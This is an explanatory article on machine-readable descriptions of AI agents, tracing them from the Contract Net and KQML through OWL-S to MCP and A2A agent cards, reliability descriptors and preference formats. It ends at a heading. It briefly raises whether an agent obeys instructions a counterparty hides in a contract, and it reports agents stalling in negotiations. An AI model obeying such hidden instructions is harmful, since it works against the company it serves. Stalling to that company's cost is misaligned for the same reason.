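# Machine-readable descriptions of AI agents and their use in assembling teams automatically

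## What agent descriptions are and why agents need a common form for them

An agent description is a structured, machine-readable statement of what an AI agent is, what it can do, what it prefers and what it promises. "Agent" here means a language model together with the tools, instructions and control code that let it carry out tasks. Programs use these descriptions to find agents that other people built and to combine several into a team for one job. The idea is older than language models. Researchers in distributed computing were designing messages for it by 1980, and web researchers developed a far more elaborate version in the early 2000s. The protocols that now connect language-model agents have revived the idea.

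Suppose a company receives a supply contract in German and wants a short review of it in English. Its planner, the program that divides a task into parts and chooses agents for them, splits the review into four tasks: translate the contract, extract each side's obligations, check those obligations against company policy, and summarise the findings for the manager who has to sign. The company built the planner, but the agents come from outside firms, called providers.

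If the company's own engineers had built the extraction agent, they could read its instructions, look up which model it runs on and test it on old contracts. They can do little of this with a provider's agent. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) describes how a program that calls someone else's agent has access to the agent's advertisement and responses, but not to its model or the control code behind them. The planner has no responses yet when it first chooses an agent, so it has to rely on the advertisement alone.

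Mittal's own example also concerns a contract. A planner asks an agent to summarise the indemnification clauses (which party covers the other's losses). It found the agent in a registry, a service that collects agent descriptions and makes them searchable. The agent runs on a small, cheap model that writes fluent legal prose but confuses who indemnifies whom. It returns a clean, well-organised summary that is wrong. The planner receives no error message or time-out, and it copies the summary into the final document.

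### The cost of wiring agents together by hand

With only four agents, it is probably sensible for the company to do without descriptions and have its engineers pick the agents, read the documentation and write the connecting code themselves. But the number of possible connections grows quickly. If any participant might have to work with any other, *n* participants make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A planner and four agents make 10 pairs, fifty participants make 1,225, and five hundred make 124,750. With a common form, each participant needs one adapter, so fifty participants need fifty adapters.

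The quadratic figure is an upper limit, because a translation agent, for example, will never need to talk to most of the others. A more realistic count includes only connections between planners and agents. If twenty companies each want access to the same 200 agents, they need 4,000 hand-made connections, but only 220 adapters if everyone uses a shared form. With hand-made connections, all twenty companies also have to repair their code when a provider changes its input format.

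*Specification of the KQML Agent-Communication Language*, a draft by Finin, Weber and colleagues (1993), describes an early project called the Palo Alto Collaborative Testbed, in which four engineering teams designed a robotic manipulator together, each with its own specialised software. The developers first met to work out what information the tools had to share. They then agreed on its form and built a wrapper for each tool that translated into and out of the shared vocabulary. Four wrappers are only slightly fewer than the six connections needed to link every pair of tools directly, and no wrapper could work until people had agreed on what the words meant. A common form still requires that agreement, but everyone who adopts the form later benefits from it.

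Ten years later, the Web had the same problem. *OWL-S* (Martin, Burstein and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of someone arranging travel to a conference, who had to select the online services, specify by hand how they fitted together, and have custom software written wherever two services had to share information. Amazon described its interface for programmers in WSDL, the Web Services Description Language, which lists a service's operations and message formats. *Bringing Semantics to Web Services*, another paper on the OWL-S project, points out that Amazon gave every input and output the type "string". A program reading the file could learn that an operation takes text, but not whether the text should be an author's name or a postcode. Programmers relied on tutorials and sample code for that.

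A language model can read the tutorial, which removes part of the old case for a formal language, but this helps less with comparing providers. Suppose thirty providers offer German-to-English translation. One quotes a price per page, another per word, a third per month, and several mention accuracy without saying at what task. A model can read all thirty descriptions and still be unable to rank the providers. Common fields with common units would make the comparison quick, provided that the information the providers enter is true.

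### Four kinds of statement

What "true" means depends on the kind of statement. A description of the extraction agent might contain four sentences that look much alike:

| Kind | Example | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Extracts obligations from English supply contracts of up to 60 pages, 95% of them correctly | A success rate clearly below 95% on contracts of that sort |
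| Property | Runs on a named model, on servers in Frankfurt | A different model or location at the time of reading |
| Preference | Takes supply contracts ahead of leases | Taking the lease first when both are on offer on equal terms |
| Promise | Returns the result within ten minutes or charges nothing | Strictly nothing, at the time of writing; later, a late result with a bill |

A capability is a kind of task an agent can complete, with the conditions under which it can complete it. A single result can neither confirm nor refute the sentence in the table, because 95% allows for some failures. Testing it requires a record of many contracts that meet the stated conditions. A failure on a 70-page contract is not evidence against it, because that contract exceeds the page limit. Without the percentage and the page limit, the sentence would say only that the agent "extracts obligations from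 contracts", and almost no result could count against that. A provider who wants to avoid being caught out therefore has a reason to omit them.

Properties are facts about the agent other than its capability, such as its operator, price or permissions. Anyone with access can verify a property with a single check, but an outside planner usually cannot see which model answered. Properties can also change, so a description that correctly names the agent's model one day may be wrong the next.

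An agent's preferences are the orderings of tasks, terms or partners that it acts on, usually for its owner. They can be observed only in its behavior. An agent that takes a lease ahead of a supply contract may have been offered more money for the lease, which is why the table includes the condition "on equal terms".

A promise commits the agent or its operator to a future action that others can check. When the provider writes it down, there is no fact yet to check it against. The provider keeps or breaks it later, and may make it without meaning to keep it. The distinction matters to a planner with a deadline. "Answers within ten minutes" could be a capability (the agent usually manages it), a property (its average last month) or a promise (someone owes a refund if it takes longer), and only a promise gives the company a claim on anybody if the answer is late.

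### From the Contract Net to OWL-S

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980), the paper that started the field, already contains all four kinds. It addresses what Smith called the connection problem, in which a node with a task to hand out must find the most suitable idle node in a network of computers to carry it out. His solution was a form of contracting in which nodes announce tasks, others bid, and the announcer awards the work. He demonstrated it in a simulated network of sensors that mapped vehicle traffic. A sensor node's bid listed its sensors, which are a capability, and its position, which is a property. The bid was also binding, which made it a promise. Sensor nodes ranked announcements by how near the announcing node was, and the protocol let a node reply that it had given a task a low ranking, so nodes could also communicate preferences.

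Smith had the nodes write all this in one "common internode language". A new node could join by listening for announcements and bidding, whereas older schemes required someone to link it explicitly to the others. The language supplied a grammar and a few general terms. The user had to add every term specific to the problem, even the word "sensor", and Smith admitted that this was the difficult part.

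KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of a working group formed in 1990 under a knowledge-sharing programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Finin and colleagues defined its message types, including "advertise", which an agent uses to declare that it is particularly suited to handling a certain class of messages. Other types let an agent ask a go-between for help. *Facilitators and Mediators* gives an example in which agent A asks the facilitator to find an agent that can answer a question. Agent B has separately told the facilitator that it accepts such questions, so the facilitator sends B the question and forwards the reply to A. KQML standardised the format of messages but not of their contents. For the contents, the sender named a language and an ontology, which is a formal vocabulary of the things in some domain and the relations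 between them.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body in Geneva with 56 members in 2000, required every agent platform to include a go-between called a "directory facilitator". It worked like the yellow pages, with agents registering their services and other agents searching the entries. Under the agent management specification (FIPA, 2001), an agent could refuse to perform a service it had advertised, and the directory could not guarantee that any entry was accurate.

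The most ambitious attempt came from the Semantic Web, the project of publishing web content in a form whose meaning programs can process. *DAML-S* (2001), a white paper from another DARPA programme, proposed an ontology of services that would let software agents discover, invoke, combine and monitor web services. Paolucci and his co-authors (2002) worked on discovery, which they said needs a language for stating capabilities and an algorithm that recognises when a request matches an advertisement. They used DAML-S as the language.

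DAML-S became OWL-S, which Martin and colleagues submitted to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) in November 2004. The W3C published the submission without endorsing it. An OWL-S description has a profile, which states what the service does so that others can find it, a process model, which sets out how the service works step by step, and a grounding, which gives the message formats and other details needed to reach it. The profile describes a function by its inputs, its outputs, the preconditions it requires and the effects it has on the world. For example, a shop's selling service requires a valid credit card as a precondition, takes the card number and expiry date as inputs, outputs a receipt, and has the effect of charging the card. A program can use such descriptions to work out chains of services itself. It can match a translation service that outputs an English contract to an extraction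 service that requires one as input, without anyone specifying their order.

### Why the service languages found few users

Hardly anyone outside research adopted this. Eight days after the date on the W3C submission, joshgrob (2004) asked on a W3C mailing list why industry had been slow to adopt OWL-S when RDF and OWL, the more general languages it builds on, were already moving from research into commercial products, and those who replied disagreed.

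Uschold (2004), at Boeing, thought the question premature because most large companies were still only trying out ordinary Web services, which have no formal semantics, and needed to master those first. Sycara, a member of the OWL-S group, advised patience because new specifications take time to absorb, and noted that even the paper clip took twenty years to perfect. Camara Melgosa, at Software AG, said that buyers had heard too many promises of automatic, intelligent integration and wanted proof. He added that industry and universities were working separately, that OWL-S was not yet a standard, and that a rival called WSMO made it hard to know which language to back. He had no doubt that large vendors would eventually need the automatic integration OWL-S promised, but was unsure whether they would build it on the W3C's languages or on something less tied to formal logic. Another reply attributed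 some of the delay to timing, since work on OWL-S began only when OWL's predecessor was already mature, and added that services are a broader subject, with less common understanding of the trade-offs.

These were guesses about something still under way, and later evidence bears on two of them. Pedrinaci and Domingue reported in *Toward the Next Wave of Services* that Web services of any kind had still not appeared on the Web in significant numbers. *An Outlook on the Future of Services and Non-Functional Properties Management* reports that one of the largest public indexes held 28,500 services, at a time when the Web had billions of pages and the telephone company Verizon alone was running an estimated 4,000 services internally. This evidence seems to support Uschold's point more than Sycara's. Many of the services were inside firms, where a programmer could ask a colleague how one worked,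 and a formal description written for strangers is of little use there.

Mittal gives a different reason, that OWL-S and its relatives required too much formality, though he does so in half a sentence and offers no evidence. Both explanations may be right, but they have different implications for describing agents. If the languages failed because there were few services to describe, rich descriptions deserve another try once thousands of public agents exist. But if they failed because filling them in was tedious, providers will leave the next elaborate form blank as well. Nobody has tested OWL-S in an open market full of services, which would show which explanation is right. The count of services makes the first explanation better supported, but the evidence is limited.

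### Today's protocols and the assumption they inherited

The current protocols require far less from a provider. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, lets an agent call tools that a server offers, each with a name, a description and a schema for its inputs and outputs. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, lets an agent delegate a task to another agent, which publishes an agent card, a JSON file that lists its skills. A planner can look for both tools and agents in registries. For the German contract, the planner might reach the company's policy database through MCP, find an extraction agent in a registry and send it the translated text through A2A. According to Mittal, both formats specify how to make the request, but neither has a field for how often the result is correct, what evidence supports the claim or when someone should check it again.

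Mittal traces this gap to an assumption carried over from the older tradition, that an advertised capability is "true, static, and known". This is slightly unfair, because the earlier designers knew that a description could be false. Finin and colleagues listed honesty as one of several policies a system might adopt, and noted that a protocol for scepticism still needed defining. Martin and colleagues warned that some services would be unreliable "or even malevolent", and left it to whoever requested a service to verify its published ratings. FIPA acknowledged the problem even more plainly in its disclaimer. None of them supplied a procedure for checking whether a description was true, but with the software of the time a system could often work without one.

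An example from OWL-S shows why. Martin and colleagues imagine a service that advertises itself as a travel agent but runs a bookseller's process. A planner selects it to book a trip, the service asks for a title and an ISBN, and the interaction fails. The false description wastes some time, and it is discovered the first time the service is used.

A language-model agent that is bad at extracting obligations is much harder to spot. It accepts the German contract's translation and returns a correctly formatted list that assigns two obligations to the wrong party. The share of contracts it gets right varies with their length and subject. Asking the agent how good it is may not help, because the answer comes from the same model and can be confidently wrong. Even a description that was accurate when published can become wrong overnight if the provider replaces the model without updating the text.

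## Stating what an agent can do and what it is

The description format limits what a provider can state about an agent. In A2A, that format is the agent card. The project froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). A version 1.0 card has fourteen top-level fields, none of which is meant for a success rate, a price or the name of a model.

### The fields of an agent card

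The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires eight of the fields and makes six optional. Google Cloud's reference for the format, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, has the same list.

| Field | Required | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | yes | A name for people to read |
| `description` | yes | The agent's purpose, in prose |
| `version` | yes | The provider's version number for the agent |
| `supportedInterfaces` | yes | Where and how to reach the agent, in order of preference |
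| `capabilities` | yes | Optional protocol features, such as streaming |
| `defaultInputModes` | yes | Media types the agent accepts, such as plain text |
| `defaultOutputModes` | yes | Media types the agent returns |
| `skills` | yes | What the agent can do |
| `provider` | no | The name and website of an organisation |
| `securitySchemes` | no | Ways for a caller to identify itself |
| `securityRequirements` | no | Which of those ways a caller must use |
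| `documentationUrl` | no | A link to further documentation |
| `iconUrl` | no | A link to an icon |
| `signatures` | no | Digital signatures for the card |

Each entry under `skills` needs an identifier, a name, a description and at least one tag. The provider may add example requests, media types that differ from the defaults, and security requirements for that skill alone. Required lists cannot be empty, so every valid card includes at least one skill.

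Suppose the provider of the agent that extracts obligations from the translated contract sells it as "Contract Checker". Its card could look like this, with placeholders for the web addresses:

```json
{
  "name": "Contract Checker",
  "description": "Finds each side's obligations in supply contracts.",
  "version": "2.4.0",
  "provider": {
    "organization": "Example Legal Software",
    "url": "(the provider's website)"
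  },
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "(the agent's address)",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": {
    "streaming": true,
    "pushNotifications": false
  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "extract-obligations",
      "name": "Extract obligations",
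      "description": "Lists who must do what, and by when, in an English supply contract of up to 60 pages.",
      "tags": ["contracts", "obligations", "legal"],
      "examples": ["List the supplier's delivery obligations."]
    }
  ]
}
```

The `capabilities` field lists features of the protocol: whether the agent can stream a result piece by piece, whether it can notify the planner's server when a task changes state, whether it offers a longer card to callers who have logged in, and which A2A extensions it supports. The field is easy to misread as a list of the tasks an agent can do. A planner can learn nothing about contracts from Contract Checker's entry there, although the entry is precise. Ghumare points out that an agent whose card does not declare push notifications must answer any request for them with a specific error, so a planner can test that line of the card with one call.

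An agent's card describes its competence only under `skills`, as text and tags. The specification describes skills as behaviours that the agent is "likely to succeed at", but it sets no standard for the text. Ghumare reproduces one of the project's sample cards, in which the only skill is described in full as "Say hi." and has one tag, "sample". Because other agents read the skills when they decide where to send work, he considers the example requests closer to product copy than to documentation.

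Contract Checker's 60-page limit is written on the card in an English sentence, so a program cannot compare it with the length of a contract unless a language model reads the sentence first.

### Text, types and conditions

Text with tags is the easiest way to state a capability. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, estimates that publishing a valid card takes twenty minutes. A simple program can match the tag "contracts" if the planner searches for that word, but not if it searches for "agreements". A language model does better because it can match a supply contract to a search for agreements, but it still has to infer what the provider meant, and two planners may infer different things. The media types hardly help, since Contract Checker accepts plain text and so does an agent that rewrites recipes. Amazon's "string" inputs caused the same problem twenty years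 ago.

A provider can also declare typed inputs and outputs, as MCP tools do. Contract Checker's schema might require the text of a contract and return a list of records, each with a party, a duty and a deadline. A program can then catch a malformed request before sending it and check the format of the result. It can also determine that the policy-checking agent, which needs a list of records in that format, can take Contract Checker's output. The schema is probably little extra work for a developer whose code already declares its types. But it leaves out much of what an agent does. For example, an agent that finds only the supplier's duties could have the same schema as one that finds both parties' duties. *Towards a Declarative Agentic Layer for Intelligent Agents in MCP-Based Server Ecosystems* (Rodríguez-Sánchez, Ruiz-Zafra and colleagues, 2026) also objects that MCP offers a flat list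 of tools with no dependencies between them, so the language model has to determine the order of the steps.

OWL-S added preconditions and effects, which are facts about the world before and after the service runs. Classical AI planning has a compact notation for them. Let *S* be the set of facts that currently hold. A planner can use a capability with preconditions *P* if *S* contains all of *P*. Using the capability removes some facts, *D*, and adds others, *A*, which gives the new state

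*S*′ = (*S* − *D*) ∪ *A*

The planner then searches for a sequence of capabilities that leads from the present state to one that contains the goal.

Suppose the company has a 40-page contract in German and wants a list of obligations. Contract Checker's effect is such a list, and its preconditions are that the text is in English and at most 60 pages long. The planner works backwards from the list to the English text it requires. The translation agent's effect is an English text and its precondition is a German one, which the company has, so the plan is to translate the contract and then extract the obligations. If the planner had only the information that both agents take text, it could send the German contract straight to Contract Checker. For a 70-page contract, the planner would find no plan, and the company would learn this before spending any money.

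Effects matter most for agents that act on the world. If an agent emails the other party or charges a credit card, the company needs to know before the first trial, because it may be unable to undo the action. OWL-S could also attach conditions to outcomes, so a shop could state in its description that an expired card leads to an error message and no charge.

All this takes a lot of work to write, mainly because of the vocabulary. Rodríguez-Sánchez and colleagues have revived the style for language-model agents in a design called DALIA. Their sample declaration of a restaurant search has location, date and party size as inputs, a list of restaurants as output, the precondition `location_known` and the postcondition `results_available`. A separate declaration lists the capabilities that a larger task needs. Booking a table, for instance, requires searching and reserving. DALIA's planner uses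 only declared operations, which should stop it from inventing steps that no agent can carry out.

DALIA prescribes no fixed vocabulary, so one provider could write `has_location` for a condition that another provider names differently, and a program that compared the two strings would not match them. Providers can agree on terms in advance, which was the purpose of the OWL-S ontologies, or let a language model decide whether two terms mean the same thing, which reintroduces guesswork. A model could probably draft the conditions for a provider, which would reduce the work of writing them, but it would still need a shared vocabulary.

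Rodríguez-Sánchez and colleagues cite an evaluation by Cemri and colleagues of 1,642 runs across seven multi-agent frameworks, which found failure rates between 41% and 86%. They attribute the failures to a lack of structure rather than to the underlying models. The failure rates are a good reason to look for remedies, but they don't show that declared preconditions would help, and the DALIA paper offers a worked scenario rather than an experiment. For the contract review, typed inputs and outputs plus explicit limits on language and length would probably provide most of the benefit of a full OWL-S description.

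### Adding a success rate

An effect in the notation above is certain. After using Contract Checker, the planner adds "a list of obligations exists" to its facts, whether or not the list is right. Mittal's proposal of June 2026 replaces this certainty with a probability. He writes *r*ᵢ(*x*) for agent *i*'s true reliability on a class of tasks, given features *x* of the input, such as length or subject. The planner can learn only one bit of information about this function from a current card, which is whether the skill is listed.

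Mittal calls the fuller statement a probabilistic capability descriptor. He wanted the smallest set of fields that could make a claim credible. In his example, an agent summarises indemnification clauses with a reliability of about 0.91. The descriptor includes the name, size and date of the benchmark behind that figure. It also records that accuracy falls beyond roughly 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), that the agent runs on version 3.2 of its backend, and that the claim is valid for thirty days.

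He would place these as optional fields beside each skill. The A2A specification tells programs to ignore fields they do not recognise, so older planners could still read the card. A2A also has an official place for additions, an `extensions` list in which each entry can carry its own parameters. Mittal left the schema to future work, so the field names in this version for Contract Checker are only one possibility:

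```json
"capabilities": {
  "streaming": true,
  "pushNotifications": false,
  "extensions": [
    {
      "uri": "(identifier of the extension)",
      "required": false,
      "params": {
        "skill": "extract-obligations",
        "reliability": 0.95,
        "countsAsCorrect": "every obligation listed, with the right party",
        "test": "(name of a public set of supply contracts)",
        "testDate": "2026-09-14",
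        "sampleSize": 200,
        "limits": {"language": "English", "maxPages": 60},
        "modelVersion": "3.2",
        "validUntil": "2026-10-14"
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

By a quirk of the format, a statement about competence has now ended up under `capabilities` after all.

Mittal's list does not include the field `countsAsCorrect`, but an accuracy figure means little without it. "Extracts obligations from contracts, 95% of them correctly" could mean 95% of obligations or 95% of contracts. If a contract has twenty obligations and the agent gets each one right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it gets the whole contract right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), which is the figure that matters to a manager who has to sign the contract.

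A reliability figure is more precise when it comes from a larger sample. If an agent handles 190 of 200 contracts correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 91% to 97%. If it handles 19 of 20 correctly, its measured rate is also 95%, but the interval runs from about 76% to 99%. Both intervals assume that the company's contracts resemble those in the test.

An average can also hide the dependence on *x*. Suppose the test contained 150 short contracts, of which the agent got 147 right, and 50 long ones, of which it got 43 right. The provider can truthfully publish 0.95, since the agent got 190 of the 200 right, but a planner with a long contract should expect a reliability of 0.86. This is why Mittal's example includes the point at which accuracy starts to fall. A provider could also publish a separate figure for each range of lengths, but that would require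 a larger test.

Size is a smaller problem. The parameters above take about 300 bytes. Google's registry accepts cards of at most 10 KB, according to Google Cloud's *JSON schemas*, so a card can hold about thirty such descriptors and little else.

A dishonest provider could easily inflate almost every field. It could change 0.95 to 0.99, add a zero to the sample size, raise the page limit to 600, postpone the expiry date by a year or misstate the model version. Mittal relies on the evidence behind the claim (which test, when, on how many samples), since a provider with a weak agent cannot easily imitate a result that others can reproduce. That holds if the test is public and somebody reruns it. Until then, a provider can falsely name a test as easily as it can inflate the reliability figure.

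A provider can mislead without making a false entry. An agent that gets 80% of contracts right has about a 7% chance of scoring at least 19 out of 20 on a random sample. If the provider draws ten such samples and publishes only the best result, it has about a 51% chance of being able to advertise a success rate of 95% or more. With samples of 200, this would almost never work, which is another reason for a planner to check the sample size before the success rate.

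Under Mittal's scheme, the planner could still use an agent that had no descriptor. It would give the agent a cautious default level of trust and run its own tests. We don't know whether real providers would fill in the fields, because Mittal's paper contains equilibrium arguments and a simulation with assumed reliabilities, but no trial with actual agents.

### Operator, model, price and other properties

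Before the company sends a confidential contract to a stranger's agent, it will want to know more than the agent's success rate. The A2A 1.0 card gives only some of that information.

| Property | Place on the card | What the planner still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Optional `provider` field | Who runs the servers and who is liable for errors |
| Underlying model | None | The model's name and version |
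| Permissions | None for the agent's own permissions | Which data and tools the agent can reach |
| Data handling | None | Where the text goes, who keeps it and for how long |
| Price | None | The amount, the unit and the currency |
| Safety testing | None | Which tests, by whom and on which version |

The operator has the best coverage, but even that field is optional. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* documents a trimmed card that omits the operator and keeps only the name, description, interfaces, version and skills.

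The designers deliberately left the model out of the card. One of the specification's guiding principles is that agents should be able to work together without revealing their plans or how their tools work, and Ghumare lists the model among the things a caller cannot see. Leaving it out protects the provider's trade secrets, but a planner that uses a second agent to check the first one's work cannot tell whether both run on the same model. Mittal argues that agents with shared training data and prompts tend to fail on the same inputs in the same way, in which case the second check would be much less useful than it seems. The card's `version` field does not solve this, because it is the provider's version number for the agent, and a provider could replace the model without changing that number.

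The card's security fields, `securitySchemes` and `securityRequirements`, specify what a caller must present to use the agent, such as an API key or an OAuth token (a credential that grants limited access). They do not list the agent's own permissions, such as whether it can send email once it has the contract. DALIA's directory comes closer to doing so. Its sample entry for a restaurant agent lists the one MCP server the agent can reach and the two operations it can carry out there, searching and reserving, so a planner can see that the agent can book a table as well as look for one.

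Because the card has no field for prices, some providers write them into the description. One card in the APIs.io directory, which catalogues companies' programming interfaces, advertises services "from $0.001" per call. A language model can read that, but a program that ranks agents by cost must first extract the number and find out what counts as a call. *AgentCard* (Tsoi, 2026) proposes a JSON format that includes pricing and, despite its name, is separate from A2A's card. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a type of document that anyone may submit to the body that sets Internet standards.

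The card doesn't cover data handling, which the company's lawyers would ask about first, or safety testing. Both are left to the page that `documentationUrl` links to, if the provider supplies one. The company might want to know whether anyone has tested if Contract Checker obeys instructions that a counterparty has hidden in a contract. A field that held only "yes" would be nearly useless. A useful entry needs the test's name, date and result, and the model version. These are much the same fields as in Mittal's descriptor, and an A2A extension could carry them in the same way.

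Outsiders can fill some of the gaps. Lane reports that APIs.io can reconstruct a provider's authentication methods from its developer portal and its rate limits from its pricing page. API Evangelist, Lane's outlet, has profiled AGNTCY, a project that supplies a directory for agents, from 45 machine-readable files on its public sites. The profile records, among other things, that AGNTCY's software is under the Apache 2.0 licence and that the project has no paid tier. This method works only for properties that can be traced in public sources, which usually excludes what happens to a contract after Contract Checker has read it.

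### How many published cards follow the format

APIs.io also collects and grades agent cards. Lane writes that the APIs.io program requested a card from every host in the catalogue (websites, developer portals, documentation, MCP servers), at both the current standard path and an older one. In July 2026, 20,185 of the 22,341 hosts answered, and 65 providers returned a card, about 0.3% of the hosts. The sample consists of companies whose programming interfaces APIs.io had already catalogued, so it misses agents elsewhere on the Web and any cards that companies exchange privately.

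The directory calls a card conformant if it passes every structural check. Cards that miss something minor, such as the default input types, count as near-conformant, and the rest fail. By September, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, the directory's own page, had far higher numbers:

| | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers with a card | 65 | 421 |
| Conformant | 10 | 258 |
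| Near-conformant | 14 | 39 |
| Failed a structural check | 41 | 124 |
| Card still at the old path | 15 | 36 |

(The September figure for near-conformant cards is the remainder after subtracting the other two grades.) The conformant share rose from 15% to 61% in about two months. New cards, a larger catalogue or both could explain the growth. In July the longest card had 25 skills, and in September eleven conformant cards had more than that. Many of these belong to providers that sell pay-per-call services to other agents, so a new kind of provider seems to account for at least part of the rise.

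The APIs.io directory says it grades cards against version 1.0 of the specification, but it appears to check at least some fields against version 0.3. It marks cards down for using `supportedInterfaces`, on the grounds that the specification has `additionalInterfaces` instead, yet version 1.0 requires `supportedInterfaces`. Clix's comparison of the two versions places `additionalInterfaces` in the older one, along with a single `protocolVersion` at the top of the card, and Google Cloud documents an older card with both fields. Of the first fourteen cards on the directory's conformant list, ten declare version 0.3 and four declare 1.0.

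If so, a correct 1.0 card may fail the check, and a card that passes may lack a field that 1.0 requires. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, warns that a program written for 0.3 will immediately fail to parse a 1.0 card, because the address and protocol version have moved. The figure of 258 counts the cards that match the directory's checks, and the number that a strict 1.0 program could read may be higher or lower.

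Some of the faults are real under either version. In July, twelve providers published `skills` as something other than a list, and one card had no name. Other providers published `capabilities` as a list when it should be an object with named fields. Lane attributes such errors to the specification changing quickly and to the lack of a tool to alert providers to faulty cards. Consistent with this, Ghumare writes that almost everything in the 2025 guides, including his own, is now wrong at the level of individual fields.

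API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026), an AI-generated report on the July data, includes the odd finding that the ten providers with conformant cards scored lower on its measure of API quality than the 41 whose cards failed. The report attributes this to the better companies having published early and never heard that the format had changed. Given the grading problem, another possibility is that some careful companies failed because they had already moved to 1.0. It is hard to know how much each explanation contributes without sorting the 41 cards by version.

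The directory also counted 2,667 skills in September, about six per provider, but they are very unevenly spread. The first fourteen cards on the conformant list account for 708 of them. Sirenic, which sells company data from official registers, lists 116. A2A does not define how large a skill is, so one provider can list a service as a single skill while another divides a similar service into fifty. The total is therefore a poor measure of what agents can do.

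A card also does not guarantee that an A2A agent is behind it. Among the ten conformant cards in July, Lane found that those of Pydantic, a software company, and Phish.in, an archive of concert recordings, pointed to MCP servers. He thinks providers want a standard way to describe themselves to agents and use the card because it is the best known.

Lane gives the presence of a card real weight in his ratings because he considers it nearly impossible to fake, since only the provider can put a card on the provider's own host. The card's presence there is good evidence of who published it, and the structural checks show that a program can parse it, but neither is evidence of whether Sirenic's agent can do the 116 things on its list.

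## Stating what an agent prefers and what it promises

An agent that can do everything on its card may still decline a task, delay it or carry it out in a way that suits somebody else. For example, Contract Checker's provider may prefer supply contracts to leases. If the provider charges per obligation found, it earns more when its agent splits one duty into three. A planner with this information beforehand could offer different terms or choose another agent.

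### Whose preferences an agent acts on

An agent's preferences can come from its owner (the person or firm it acts for), from the operator that runs it, or from the model. In December 2025, Anthropic let about seventy owners tell Claude agents what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices and in what negotiating style, and the agents closed 186 deals worth over $4,000 (Erdogan, Suzgun et al., *Who Should Know What?*, 2026). A marketplace that operated such agents for a fee per sale would prefer quick deals over good ones, and could write that preference into the agents' instructions.

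An agent's behaviour also depends on the tendencies of its underlying model, which nobody writes down. Erdogan and colleagues told agents on ten models to maximise their own gains. In one experiment, a buyer and a seller on the same model exchanged up to six messages about a price, and each knew the other's limit. Sellers who made the first offer kept 98.7% of the joint gain on Grok 4.7 and 74.5% on GPT-5.1.

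Stalling is easy to miss because the agents usually agree in the end. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 supply-chain negotiations in which only the buyer's agent had information about demand. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of them, but took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. The delay cost 21% to 34% of the best achievable surplus, depending on how patient the parties were.

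### Four ways to write a preference down

The simplest way to state a preference is as a hard constraint, such as "servers in the EU, and at most €40 per contract". *Semantic Matchmaking as Non-Monotonic Reasoning* (Di Noia, Di Sciascio and Donini, 2011) expresses both the request and the offer as logical formulas. The two are incompatible if they cannot both be true, and the offer fully meets the request if it implies the request. An offer from Contract Checker that specifies Frankfurt but no price falls in between, because the price is still to be settled. The method ranks such offers by how much is still open, and finds near misses by working out which requirements the buyer would have to give up. Owners usually know their deal-breakers, so constraints are easy to collect, but constraints alone cannot rank two offers that both satisfy them completely.

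Weighted utilities can. Suppose the company scores an offer as

*U* = 2*a* − *p* − 0.5*t*

where *a* is accuracy in percentage points above 90, *p* the price in euros and *t* the time in minutes. An agent with 95% accuracy that charges €20 and takes ten minutes scores −15. One with 92% accuracy that charges €10 and takes four minutes scores −8, so the company prefers it. If the weight on accuracy is 5 instead of 2, the scores become 0 and −2 and the order reverses. The computation is trivial, but the owner has to supply weights that few people could state with confidence. A plain sum also cannot express that speed matters only when the contract is due today.

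A utility function can include a hard limit. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) bases a buyer's payoff on its reservation price *b*, the most it will pay. A deal at price *p* gives the buyer *b* − *p* if *p* is at most *b* and minus infinity if *p* is higher, while no deal gives it zero.

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, lets one preference depend on another. Contract Checker's provider could state three rules, each of which applies when everything else is equal:

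- A supply contract is better than a lease.
- For a supply contract, a price per page is better than a flat fee.
- For a lease, a flat fee is better than a price per page.

A program can derive a complete ranking from these rules, from best to worst: supply contract per page, supply contract at a flat fee, lease at a flat fee, lease per page. If the provider adds that an overnight deadline is better than a one-hour deadline, the rules no longer rank every pair. For example, they don't determine whether the provider would prefer a supply contract with a one-hour deadline or a lease with an overnight deadline, because they include no way to weigh the type of contract against the deadline.

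A program compares two outcomes by looking for a chain of single improvements that leads from one to the other. *CP-nets* (2011) shows that for yes-or-no features, the time this takes grows with the square of the number of features if the dependencies form a tree, but that the problem is NP-complete for some more complex networks. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, proved that it is PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder still, when dependencies may form cycles. Their proofs translate planning problems with preconditions and effects into CP-nets. This is less of a problem for agent descriptions, since five yes-or-no features have only 32 combinations and a program can check them all.

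Bidding languages let providers attach prices to bundles of tasks. With an OR bid, "extraction for €20 OR policy check for €15", the planner may take either task or both, and pays €35 for both. With an XOR bid, it may take only one of the listed options. A provider with capacity for only one of the two tasks can therefore bid "extraction for €20 XOR policy check for €15", a limit that OR bids cannot express. XOR bids can represent any set of bundle prices, but may require a very long list. To offer every combination of ten independently priced tasks, a provider needs ten OR bids or 1,023 XOR bids. When there are many providers, finding the cheapest set of bids that covers a whole job is a hard combinatorial problem.

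For a small job like the contract review, a few hard constraints and a price would probably be enough. CP-nets are worth the extra work when the owner can say which option is better but not by how much.

### What to disclose and what to keep back

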